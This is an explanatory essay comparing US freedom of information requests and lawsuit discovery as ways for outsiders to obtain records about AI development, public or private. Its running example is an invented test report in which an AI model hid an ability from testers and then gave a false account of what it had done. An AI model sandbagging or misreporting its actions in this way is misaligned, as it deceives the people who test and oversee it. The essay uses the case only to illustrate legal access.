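# Freedom of information requests and lawsuits as ways to learn about AI development

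## Two ways of getting at hidden documents

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is a United States federal law that gives anyone the right to request records from federal agencies. Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side can compel documents and sworn testimony from the other. Both can force the release of documents that their holders would rather keep private. FOIA applies to the executive branch of the federal government, so private companies can ignore FOIA requests. Discovery applies to the parties to a lawsuit, which in AI cases have mostly been companies.

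Private companies build the most capable AI models today. Some writers want the government to build or own them. If it did, outsiders would need a different legal tool to find out what was going on inside. Without looking closely at how each tool works, it is hard to say whether they would learn more or less.

### Asking an agency

Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and it took effect on July 4, 1967. According to Metcalfe's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), 5 U.S.C. § 552 (1966)*, it was the third law of its kind in the world, after Sweden's and Finland's.

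A requester writes to the agency that probably holds the records and describes them well enough for its staff to find them. The requester need not give a reason or be American, since the statute, which GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* prints in full, opens agency records to "any person". The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, and can generally take up to ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a search through a very large volume of files. Its staff look for matching records, read them, and black out whatever falls under one of nine exemptions. These cover, among other things, classified information, trade secrets that the government obtained from a company, and many internal memos. Staff must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. They may rely on an exemption only if they can foresee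 harm to the interest it protects, or if some other law forbids disclosure.

A requester who is refused can appeal to the head of the agency and, if that fails, sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. The judge decides afresh whether the agency can withhold the records, may read them in private, and requires the agency to justify its secrecy. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy describes its suit concerning the unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models. A FOIA suit differs from discovery, which also involves a court, because the plaintiff is suing for the records themselves and needs no other complaint against the agency.

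FOIA covers only records that already exist, so an agency has no duty to write a new one or answer questions. The law applies to the executive branch, including departments, the military, independent regulators and government-controlled corporations. It does not apply to Congress, the federal courts, state governments or private businesses, according to the Census Bureau's *FOIA Request Process FAQs*. However, it covers a company's documents once an agency obtains a copy. If an AI developer sends a safety test to the Commerce Department, for example, the department's copy is an agency record (a document that an agency created or obtained and controls). Anyone can ask for it, though the department may still have grounds to refuse.

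### Suing a company

Discovery is available only in a lawsuit, and the plaintiff must allege that the defendant broke a contract, copied a book, caused an injury or did some other wrong for which the law offers a remedy.

Once the case is under way, the lawyers for both sides meet to plan the exchange of evidence. Within 14 days of that meeting, each side must normally name the people and describe the documents it may use to support its case. Each side can then request material from the other, such as emails, memos, chat logs and databases. The lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in transcribed sessions called depositions.

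*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the limits for this stage. Rule 26 lets a party obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportional to the needs of the case, and not privileged. The best-known privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A party that withholds something as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the opponent to contest the claim. If the two sides cannot agree, the judge decides.

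The chapter *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* describes the purpose of discovery as finding facts and reducing surprise at trial, which serves the litigants. Anything the public learns from discovery is a by-product of their dispute, whereas Congress wrote FOIA to inform the public.

Rule 26 does not exempt the government from discovery when it is a party. But people who sue a federal agency often want a court to overturn a decision, and the court then normally works from the administrative record, a file the agency compiles of the materials behind that decision. Rule 26 exempts such cases from the initial exchange of names and documents, and the plaintiff usually gets little beyond the file. A company sued for fraud or copyright infringement has no equivalent file, so the plaintiff's lawyers have to search its email for the facts. Discovery therefore tends to reveal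 much more about companies than about agencies.

### Why people compare them

Much of the debate over who should build advanced AI is about accountability, and people on both sides tend to assume that one arrangement would be more transparent. They usually call this AI artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive tasks.

One camp starts from the secrecy of companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on what would follow if the US government took direct control of AGI development, describes today's private development as subject to "minimal oversight". The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, complained in October 2026 that the overwhelming majority of people have "no visibility into the labs". A milder proposal is for the government to hold shares. Wilkins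 and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, treat public shareholding as a question of whether the public will get a say in what a handful of companies do. But they concede that public debate played "little or no role" when the Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, and then stakes in more than two dozen other companies. A government can evidently become an owner without letting the public see much of how it happened.

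The other camp is concerned with the secrecy of the state. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) prefers corporations with many shareholders to a nationalized project, partly because corporations sit in "civil society where there is more transparency" than in a project that the security state runs. He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed. This is a fair warning about one kind of government project, but the claim about companies gets only half a sentence in a list of advantages. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom lists disclosure requirements among the reasons why several leading AI companies had chosen not to sell shares to the public, which weakens his claim that civil society is more transparent.

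Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues more carefully that if a single centralized project replaced several competing ones, fewer outsiders would have the technical skill and the motive to expose malpractice. The project's designers could build in transparency about capabilities and risks, but a later government could reverse that policy more easily than it could abolish competition between companies. Forethought thinks centralization is probably bad on balance but is very unsure. Its argument is mainly about who could spot wrongdoing rather than who could obtain documents, and a rival laboratory with the expertise to spot it may still have no right to read internal memos.

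Government projects also differ a great deal in how open they are. An essay in Lawfare urges the United States to model its AI effort on the Apollo program, which it praises for openness, and to avoid the closed model of the Manhattan Project. Both were federal programs, so one can say very little about the visibility of a government-run AI project without knowing which records the law would let people see. The same is true of a company-run project.

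### Opponent, judge, public

The word "disclosure" is ambiguous because lawyers use it whether a document is given to an opponent, a judge or the public.

Most of what a company hands over in discovery goes only to its opponent. The company can ask for a protective order, a court order that limits who may see or use the material, and Rule 26 lists trade secrets and confidential research among the things a judge may protect this way. The plaintiff's lawyers may then read thousands of internal messages about a model but be barred from disclosing them outside the case.

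Some documents go on to the judge, usually because one side attaches them to a motion. Even then, the court may seal them from public view. Under FOIA, too, a judge may read an agency's records in private and conclude that the agency was right to withhold them.

A document from a lawsuit reaches the public when it enters the open court file or when lawyers use it at a public trial. This can happen even if the plaintiff loses. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a three-week trial revealed the founders' dealings before the judge dismissed the case because it was filed too late. FOIA is more direct, because the agency sends the record to the requester, who may publish it. Once people have requested the same released record three times, the agency must post it online.

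The public learns something only from this last kind of disclosure, because a memo seen only by an opponent or a judge stays hidden from everyone else.

### Five tests

The two procedures differ too much for a general verdict such as "more transparent" to mean much, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each.

1. Who can start the process? Anyone can file a FOIA request, and an ordinary requester pays nothing for the first two hours of searching or the first hundred pages of copies. Only someone with a legal claim can start a lawsuit, and a large one costs a great deal of money. Curiosity about what a laboratory has found, or even fear of it, is not a claim.

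2. Which subjects does it reach? A FOIA requester picks the subject, within whatever records the agency has. In discovery the claim picks it. An author who sues over copied books can demand records about the books, and will have trouble persuading a judge that tests for dangerous behavior are relevant.

3. Who decides what stays hidden? Under FOIA the agency decides first, and a judge can overrule it if the requester sues. In a lawsuit the company's own lawyers make the first cut and the judge rules on disputes. The opponent has a hand in it too, since a plaintiff who settles may never put the documents in front of the public at all.

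4. How long does it take? FOIA's 20 working days are a deadline for a decision, and agencies generally miss it. FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics* says that large requests frequently take months or years. A journalist who shows an urgent need to inform the public about government activity can ask to jump the queue. A lawsuit has no fixed date by which any document must become public.

5. How complete is the result? An agency must normally mark on the released page how much it has cut and under which exemption, and must estimate the volume of what it has withheld. The reader can at least see the size of the hole. Trial exhibits come with no such markings. Lawyers chose them because they helped to win the case, and the public has little means of knowing what the unused documents contained.

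These answers come from the rules as written, and either procedure may work better or worse in practice. Still, they suggest that neither is better in every respect. A FOIA request is far easier to start and lets the requester choose the subject. Discovery can compel people to answer questions under oath, which FOIA cannot, and it can reach a company's candid internal email.

### An invented report

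To compare the two methods, suppose that a testing team writes an internal report on a new AI model. The team has found that the model deceived its testers by hiding an ability during the tests and then giving a false account of what it had done. The report contains the test results and excerpts from the model's output. It also describes the training method that the team suspects of causing the behavior, names the employees who ran the tests, and recommends that management delay the release. A lawyer has attached a short note about what the organization might have to tell others.

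The same report could belong to a federal agency or to a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models. The agency runs a government AI project, a hypothetical program in which the state builds or owns such models. In both cases, nobody outside the organization has heard of the report.

Such documents can also come out through congressional inquiries, inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies), leaks, companies' mandatory securities filings, or voluntary publication, but this section compares only freedom of information requests and lawsuits.

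An outsider could file a FOIA request with the agency right away. The request has to describe the records sought but doesn't have to prove that they exist, so a reporter could ask for every test report on deception from the past year and might get this one. The agency would then review it for exemptions, and could try to claim a different one for almost every part, from the training method to the lawyer's note.

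The reporter has no legal right to demand the report from the company. Somebody else would need a legal claim to which the report was relevant. An investor might allege that the company lied about its safety testing, or a customer might allege that the model caused an injury. That person would have to sue and pay for the opening stages of the case without knowing that the report, the most useful piece of evidence, existed.

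## What FOIA would reach in a government AI project

How much of the hypothetical test report a journalist could get depends heavily on which agency wrote it. A civilian science agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has few special grounds for withholding technical work, while an intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), has its own secrecy laws. A government AI project could be housed in either kind of agency.

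### Which offices are agencies

FOIA's definition of an agency, in Title 5 of the US Code, includes the Executive Office of the President. But in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court excluded the President's immediate personal staff and any unit whose only job is to advise and assist the President. An office within the Executive Office counts as an agency only if it has some authority of its own.

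The National Security Council, which coordinates foreign, military and intelligence policy, fails this test. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that decides many FOIA cases, ruled in 1996 that the council is not an agency, and the federal appeals court in New York agreed in 2016. Some related offices seem to pass. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy as agencies. It cites FOIA regulations that the first office has proposed and the second has in force. A complaint is only one side's argument, but an office that writes FOIA regulations would find it hard to deny that FOIA applies to it.

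A laboratory with thousands of staff would almost certainly belong to a department, and NIST and the NSA are both clearly agencies. But the council's staff might make the project's biggest decisions, such as whether to deploy a model that had deceived its testers. The public would have no FOIA right to the council's files while the President was in office. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 opens such files to requests five years after a President leaves, and lets the President close some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. A reporter who needed records sooner would do better to ask the department for its copies of whatever it sent to the White House.

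### Records in a contractor's files

The Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989) that a document is an agency record only if the agency controls it when the request arrives. A report by the agency's own testing team easily meets this requirement.

FOIA may not reach a contractor's report, and a government AI project would probably depend on contractors, which already run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The law covers information that a contractor maintains for an agency, but only "for the purposes of records management". That phrase describes a company that stores an agency's files, but it does not clearly describe one that does research for the agency and keeps its own notes.

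Courts have ruled both ways on whether FOIA covers research data held outside the agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The Supreme Court ruled against them because the agency had never obtained the data, even though it had a right to do so. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the D.C. Circuit decided that data tapes held by a contractor were agency records because the agency had closely supervised the work. The court considered whether the creator meant to keep control of the material, how freely the agency could use and dispose of it, how much agency staff had read or relied on it, and whether it had become part of the agency's files.

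Under the Energy Department's regulations, the public can generally request a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property, even while the contractor has them. A contract's ownership clause could therefore determine whether FOIA applied to most of an AI project's safety tests.

If FOIA fails here, Congress can still ask the contractor for its files, but that has become harder too. In November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their government work, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Companies that refuse could lose their contracts, according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026).

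### Files that nobody has to search

The CIA Information Act of 1984 excuses the CIA from searching its "operational files", which include files on the technical systems it uses to collect foreign intelligence. Congress later passed similar exceptions for the NSA and other intelligence agencies. If the hypothetical report is in such a file, the agency's FOIA staff don't have to look for it, and the request ends without anyone reviewing the report.

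The report may not be in one. A model that the NSA built to sort intercepted messages fits the description well. A general-purpose model that also writes code and proves theorems fits less well, as do its testers' files.

The 1984 law also makes an exception when the CIA's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee investigates an intelligence activity for illegality or impropriety. Files on the subject of that investigation become open to search again. An official inquiry into whether managers had suppressed the test report could therefore help the reporter, even if the investigators published nothing.

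A separate FOIA exclusion lets the FBI treat its records on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or international terrorism as though FOIA did not apply, if the existence of those records is classified. This might cover an investigation into foreign spies who had stolen a model. A science agency's files have no such protection, so its staff would have to search for the report.

### Classified information

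Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The order in force is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. President Trump and President Biden both kept it, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirms that it still governed classification in August 2026. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system.)

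The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 1 sets out the order's four conditions for classifying something in the first place:

1. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision.
2. The US government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it by or for the government.
3. The information must concern a subject on the order's list.
4. The official must determine that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

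The limits on which subjects the government can classify would rarely stop it from withholding records about an AI project. The permitted subjects include weapons systems, intelligence methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to it. According to the Justice Department's guide, a court in 1993 let the NSA withhold mathematical principles and techniques from one of its treatises. A method for training an AI model is not very different from those techniques.

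The condition about government ownership or control matters more for the choice between public and private development. A company's report on a model it built with its own money normally can't be classified, however alarming its contents. If a government team wrote the same report, officials could classify it immediately. Nationalizing a laboratory would therefore give officials a power to keep secrets that they mostly lack today.

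The order limits that power. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to avoid embarrassment. They also may not classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, which would help a reporter dealing with a science agency. The Justice Department notes that to withhold information as classified, officials must have actually classified it, not just been able to. But the order lets a senior official classify a document even after a FOIA request for it has arrived, so a failure to classify it earlier is easy to correct.

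Suppose the science agency never classifies the training method but fears that someone could use it to build a dangerous model. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies once used Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, to withhold such information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy relied on it to withhold data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covers only employee relations and human resources. To withhold the training method, the science agency would have to classify it or find another law that made it secret.

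### Secrecy laws that Congress has already passed

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that those other laws protect from disclosure. A qualifying law must leave officials no discretion about withholding the information, set particular criteria for withholding it, or identify particular types of material to withhold. If Congress passed the law after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3 expressly.

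The leading case is *CIA v. Sims* (1985). In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA paid for MKULTRA, a research program on controlling human behavior, at 80 or more universities and other institutions. Two requesters wanted the names of the institutions and researchers. The CIA relied on the National Security Act of 1947, which made its director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". The Supreme Court held that the Act was a qualifying law and that the names fell within it. It defined an intelligence source as anyone who provides, or is engaged by the agency to provide, information the agency needs for its legal duties. The agency did not have to show that it had promised the researchers confidentiality.

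By the same logic, outside scientists whom the CIA paid to test an AI model could count as intelligence sources. An even broader law from 1959 protects the NSA's organization, its functions and "any information with respect to the activities thereof". Read literally, that law covers the entire invented report, including the testers' names and the date.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some information secret because of its subject alone. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. A document containing such data is secret from the moment someone writes it, without anyone having to judge whether that particular document is dangerous.

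The government has argued that this applies even to private citizens who work from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

If Congress passed a law like this for advanced AI, a company's test report could become as secret as a government agency's. Whether the government or a company developed the AI would then matter much less for what the public could learn.

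### What companies give to the government

A government AI project would probably use chips, software and perhaps whole models from private companies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a "person", which includes a company.

Until 2019, many courts asked whether releasing such information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain it in future. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store had taken in food stamps. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left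 open whether the assurance is always necessary.

AI companies can easily meet this standard. The June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models also directs officials to use confidentiality and intellectual property protections. In *New AI Executive Order*, Jenner & Block lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) advise developers to insist on legal and technical assurances before they hand anything over. A company that follows this advice gets better security and a stronger Exemption 4 claim.

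Before an agency releases a company's business information, it must generally notify the company and hear its objections. The company can then sue to stop the release. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for an official to disclose such material without legal authority. A reporter may therefore have to argue with the company's lawyers as well as the agency's.

Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government produced itself. If the science agency built the model, it could not use this exemption to withhold the training method, even if the method were commercially valuable. The agency could withhold the same details much more easily if a company built the model and the agency only tested it.

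Federal law lets government laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies. Officials must protect the confidential business information that a company brings to the work. They may also withhold results of the joint research from FOIA for up to five years, if those results would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. If one of those agreements takes this form, the center could withhold its own findings from reporters for up to five years.

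The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further for cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. When a company shares either with the government under the act, officials must withhold it from FOIA requesters, and state and local records laws do not apply to it. A report that a model could exploit a particular security hole might qualify, but a report that the model had lied about its ability in chemistry would not, unless it also described a threat to a computer system.

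A temporary measure keeps the act in force only until December 11, 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. If the act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force.

States are doing something similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The act exempts both from the state's public records law. The public is due to get annual summaries instead, without the companies' names. This is a reasonable trade if secrecy makes companies more candid with the regulator,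 but it means a report can reach the government without becoming any more visible to outsiders.

In all these cases the company still has its own copy. A person who sues the company can ask for it in discovery, whatever the agency has done with the agency's copy.

### Advice, lawyers and the President

Exemption 5 covers memos within or between agencies that a private party could not normally obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. In practice, it lets agencies withhold memos under several of the privileges that apply in ordinary litigation.

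The deliberative process privilege protects opinions and recommendations that come before a decision, so that officials can speak frankly. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group requested draft opinions in which biologists had concluded that a proposed rule for power plants would endanger protected species. The rule later changed, and the agencies never adopted the drafts. The Supreme Court let the agencies withhold the drafts, even though they contained the staff's final conclusions about that version of the rule.

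The recommendation in the invented report is much like this. The testers want to delay the model, and management has yet to decide. If management released the model anyway, the agency could withhold the testers' advice as part of its deliberations, even though that advice is what the public would most want to read if something later went wrong.

Even when the deliberative privilege protects advice, an agency must usually release factual material that it can separate from that advice, such as the number of times the model misreported its own actions. The privilege also doesn't apply to records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

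The lawyer's note has stronger protection. Attorney-client privilege applies to agencies as it does to companies, and FOIA puts no 25-year limit on it.

A third privilege, for presidential communications, covers documents that the President or close White House advisers asked for and received while working on presidential decisions. It can protect an entire document, including the facts in it. The D.C. Circuit made clear in a 2004 case about pardon records that a report that never left the agency does not qualify. But if a senior White House adviser had asked for the report to help the President decide what to do about the model, the agency would have a good argument for withholding all of it.

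Exemption 5 generally does not cover letters from companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers that Indian tribes had sent to the Interior Department to support their own water claims. The same reasoning would apply to letters from an AI developer lobbying an agency to approve its model, although the agency might still try to withhold them under Exemption 4.

### The foreseeable harm rule

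In 2016, Congress added the requirement that an agency foresee harm from disclosure, because it was concerned that some agencies were overusing the exemptions, especially Exemption 5.

The rule has affected Exemption 5 the most. In a 2021 case about the FBI's impersonation of journalists, the D.C. Circuit required agencies to explain concretely why disclosure "would", not just "could", damage their deliberations. *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, collects later rulings that take a similar approach. In one, a judge ordered the release of some legal advice because the agency had written only that disclosure would undermine attorney-client privilege.

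Courts disagree about what counts as harm under Exemption 4. Some district judges have treated the loss of confidentiality as harm in itself, which leaves the rule with almost no effect. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the appeals court in New York required commercial or financial harm to the company that supplied the information, and found it in the likelihood that competitors would benefit. An AI developer could usually make the same argument about a training method. It would have more trouble making it about a finding that its model was deceptive, since disclosure might hurt the company's reputation without helping competitors.

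The rule helps little against national security secrecy. It does not apply to Exemption 3. Under Exemption 1, the official who classified the document has already predicted harm, so the rule mostly requires the agency to repeat a judgment it has already made. The science agency would have to justify its cuts to the recommendation in some detail, while the NSA could rely on its 1959 law and say nothing about harm.

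### What the reporter would receive

If the science agency had classified nothing and no company had supplied the model, the reporter would probably receive a readable document with some cuts. It would include the test results, most of the model's output and a description of the training method. The agency would black out the recommendation and the lawyer's note. It might also remove the testers' names under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, though the names of ordinary federal employees are usually public.

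If the same agency had classified the method and the results, the reporter might get only a title, a date and several blacked-out pages under the same law. What FOIA reveals therefore depends heavily on how freely officials classify. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls overclassification "rampant" under administrations of both parties.

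An intelligence agency might refuse to confirm or deny that the report existed, which is called a Glomar response. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA declined to confirm or deny that it had any.

An agency may respond this way when admitting that a record exists would reveal exempt information. The D.C. Circuit (2025) restated this rule in a case where the agencies had cited exemptions for national security, other secrecy laws, privacy and law enforcement. In *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021), the same court rejected the argument that an agency must show that an answer would harm national security in every plausible circumstance.

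The invented request looks like a good candidate for a Glomar response. If the NSA admitted to having a report on deception by an AI model, it would reveal that it was building or testing such models, and perhaps that one had misbehaved. A Glomar response is harder to defend when the government has already disclosed the secret. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any interest in drone strikes, because the President and other senior officials had discussed them in public. If the President had announced a national AI project at the NSA, the agency could hardly refuse to say whether the project existed, but it could still try to avoid confirming a particular test.

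### Asking a judge

If the reporter sues, the agency normally defends its refusal with sworn statements and a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the exemption the agency claims for it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit complained that a requester cannot argue effectively about documents that only the agency has seen.

Agencies seldom produce an index before a lawsuit. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked the Commerce Department for one at the outset. A reporter could learn from an entry such as "test report, 40 pages, deception, March 3" that the agency had found something, even if every page stayed secret. When such an entry would reveal too much, the agency can show the details to the judge alone or avoid the index altogether with a Glomar response.

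In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not question an agency's decision to classify a record. Congress overrode that ruling the next year and told judges to decide such cases afresh. It also expected them to give "substantial weight" to agencies' statements about classified records, and in practice this has mattered more than the power to decide afresh. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Exemption 1*, an agency is likely to win if its statement is plausible, reasonably specific and logically connected to the exemption, and if nothing contradicts it.

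Judges give several reasons for this deference. The Constitution makes the President responsible for national security. Agencies know more about foreign adversaries than judges do, and a detail that looks harmless may be revealing when an adversary combines it with others. Another reason is that an agency's account of the threat "will always be speculative to some extent", according to rulings quoted in the Justice Department's guide.

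These are fair points, but they favor the agency in almost any close case. The reporter has not seen the document and usually has no evidence to contradict the sworn statement. In a case about AI, few judges could tell whether a training method was a dangerous secret or something every laboratory already knew. Reading the report in private would help a judge assess the testers' recommendation, but the judge would still lack the expertise to assess training methods. A judge also cannot release properly classified information simply because the public would benefit from it. The government therefore seldom needs the state secrets privilege in a FOIA suit, although the privilege matters in other cases.

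Judges sometimes refuse to defer to agencies, especially when the dispute is about what a law means. In August 2013, Judge Beryl Howell ruled against the CIA in a suit by the nonprofit National Security Counselors. The CIA Act lets the agency withhold information about its organization, functions and personnel, including names, titles, salaries and numbers of staff. The CIA had used the act to withhold anything related to those subjects, which, as the Federation of American Scientists observed, cover almost everything the agency does. Howell called this reading "inappropriately broad" and limited the act to the specific kinds of personnel-related information it lists.

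On that reading, the CIA could use the act to remove the testers' names from the hypothetical report but not to withhold the test results. To withhold the results, it could still invoke Exemption 1 or the law on intelligence sources and methods it used in *Sims*.

### Waiting for declassification

If the report is classified, it may still become public eventually. The official who classifies information sets a date for declassifying it, up to 25 years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*. If the date is sooner than that, officials may extend it.

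Under section 3.3 of the order, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified on December 31 of the 25th year after their origin, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. For a report the science agency's team wrote in 2026, that date would be December 31, 2051. The deliberative process privilege would expire at about the same time, so the public might then see the testers' recommendation as well.

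The 25-year rule covers only records that the National Archives has judged worth keeping forever, which are a small share of what the government produces. An agency may lawfully destroy a routine test report long before 2051. The order also lets agencies exempt several kinds of information, such as details of cryptologic systems and information that would reveal current vulnerabilities in systems related to national security.

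The White House's *21st Century Government* presented the order as the first to establish that no record may stay classified indefinitely. For most records that agencies exempt at 25 years, the next deadline is 50 years, but it is 75 years for information that would identify a confidential human source or reveal key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction. Agencies can seek further extensions in extraordinary cases.

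The reporter does not have to wait for the automatic date. Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document, unless it is in an operational file that is exempt from search. A requester who loses can appeal to an interagency panel whose rulings only the President can overturn. In August 2026, ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline for a decision.

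A President can also declassify a document at any time and for any reason. In mid-2026, President Trump said that one of his officials could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A government that wanted to make its AI project look good could declassify the reassuring tests and keep the invented report secret.

Declassification removes only Exemption 1. If the NSA wrote the report in 2026 and exempted it from declassification at 25 years, the order would normally declassify it by the end of 2076. The agency could still withhold it under the 1959 law, which has no expiry date.

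## How a company's document becomes public through a lawsuit

A company could keep the hypothetical report secret by not publishing it, and would need no exemption or classification stamp to do so. For the report to become public through a lawsuit, someone has to sue, get far enough to demand documents, and obtain it. Then a lawyer has to use it in court, and the judge has to leave it unsealed.

### Finding someone who can sue

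A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. People who merely fear that a deceptive model will do harm someday don't have standing.

The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages, because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The others had a false alert in their files, but it had not yet hurt them. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

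Customers may have given up the right to sue. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts must generally enforce a contract clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator. Companies often put such a clause in their terms of service, along with a ban on class actions. Arbitrators usually allow much less discovery than judges do, and an arbitration has no public court file where the report could end up. If a judge refuses to send a case to arbitration, the company can appeal at once, and since *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the trial court must pause the case until the appeal is over.

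An arbitration clause generally binds only the people who agreed to it. An author whose books the company copied usually hasn't agreed to one, and neither has a bystander who was hurt when someone else misused the model.

### Surviving the motion to dismiss

The company will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint, even if true, describes no legal wrong. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), complaints in federal court have needed enough facts to make the claim plausible. This requirement is hard to meet when suing an AI developer, because the most useful facts are in the developer's files.

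Rule 26(d) normally bars both sides from seeking evidence until their lawyers have held the planning meeting. Discovery can then go ahead while the judge considers the motion to dismiss, unless the judge pauses it.

Even a wealthy plaintiff can fail here. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of poaching employees to get its trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, writing that it "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The complaint instead described eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI revised the complaint, but that version failed too in June 2026, with no further chance to amend, according to Law360's case-tracking page *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025).

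Investors who sue have a harder time getting documents. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, discovery stops automatically while a motion to dismiss is pending, unless the judge finds that particular discovery is needed to preserve evidence or avoid undue prejudice. The complaint must also identify each misleading statement and give facts that strongly suggest the company knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. An investor who suspected that a company had lied about its safety testing would therefore need inside information, often from former employees, before getting any of the company's internal documents through discovery.

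Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can also demand some of its books and records for a proper purpose, without first filing a fraud suit. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and it now covers mainly formal records such as board minutes and materials the board received. The hypothetical report would probably qualify only if someone had sent it to the board.

### Asking for the report

If the case survives, the plaintiff's lawyers send the company written requests for categories of documents, such as everything about deception in its tests of a certain model. Like FOIA requesters, they don't need to know that any particular report exists. The company normally has 30 days to respond.

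Under Rule 26(b)(1), whatever they ask for must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, according to *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, a court considers:

- how important the issues in the case are
- how much money is in dispute
- which side has better access to the information
- what resources each side has
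- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

Several of the proportionality factors favor a request to a large AI company, since the company holds nearly all the evidence and can afford to search for it. Relevance is often the bigger obstacle. Until 2015, a judge who saw good cause could extend discovery to anything relevant to the subject matter of the lawsuit. e-Discovery Team's *New Rule 26* lists that provision among the text deleted from the rule. A plaintiff in federal court now has to tie each request to a claim or defense that a party has raised.

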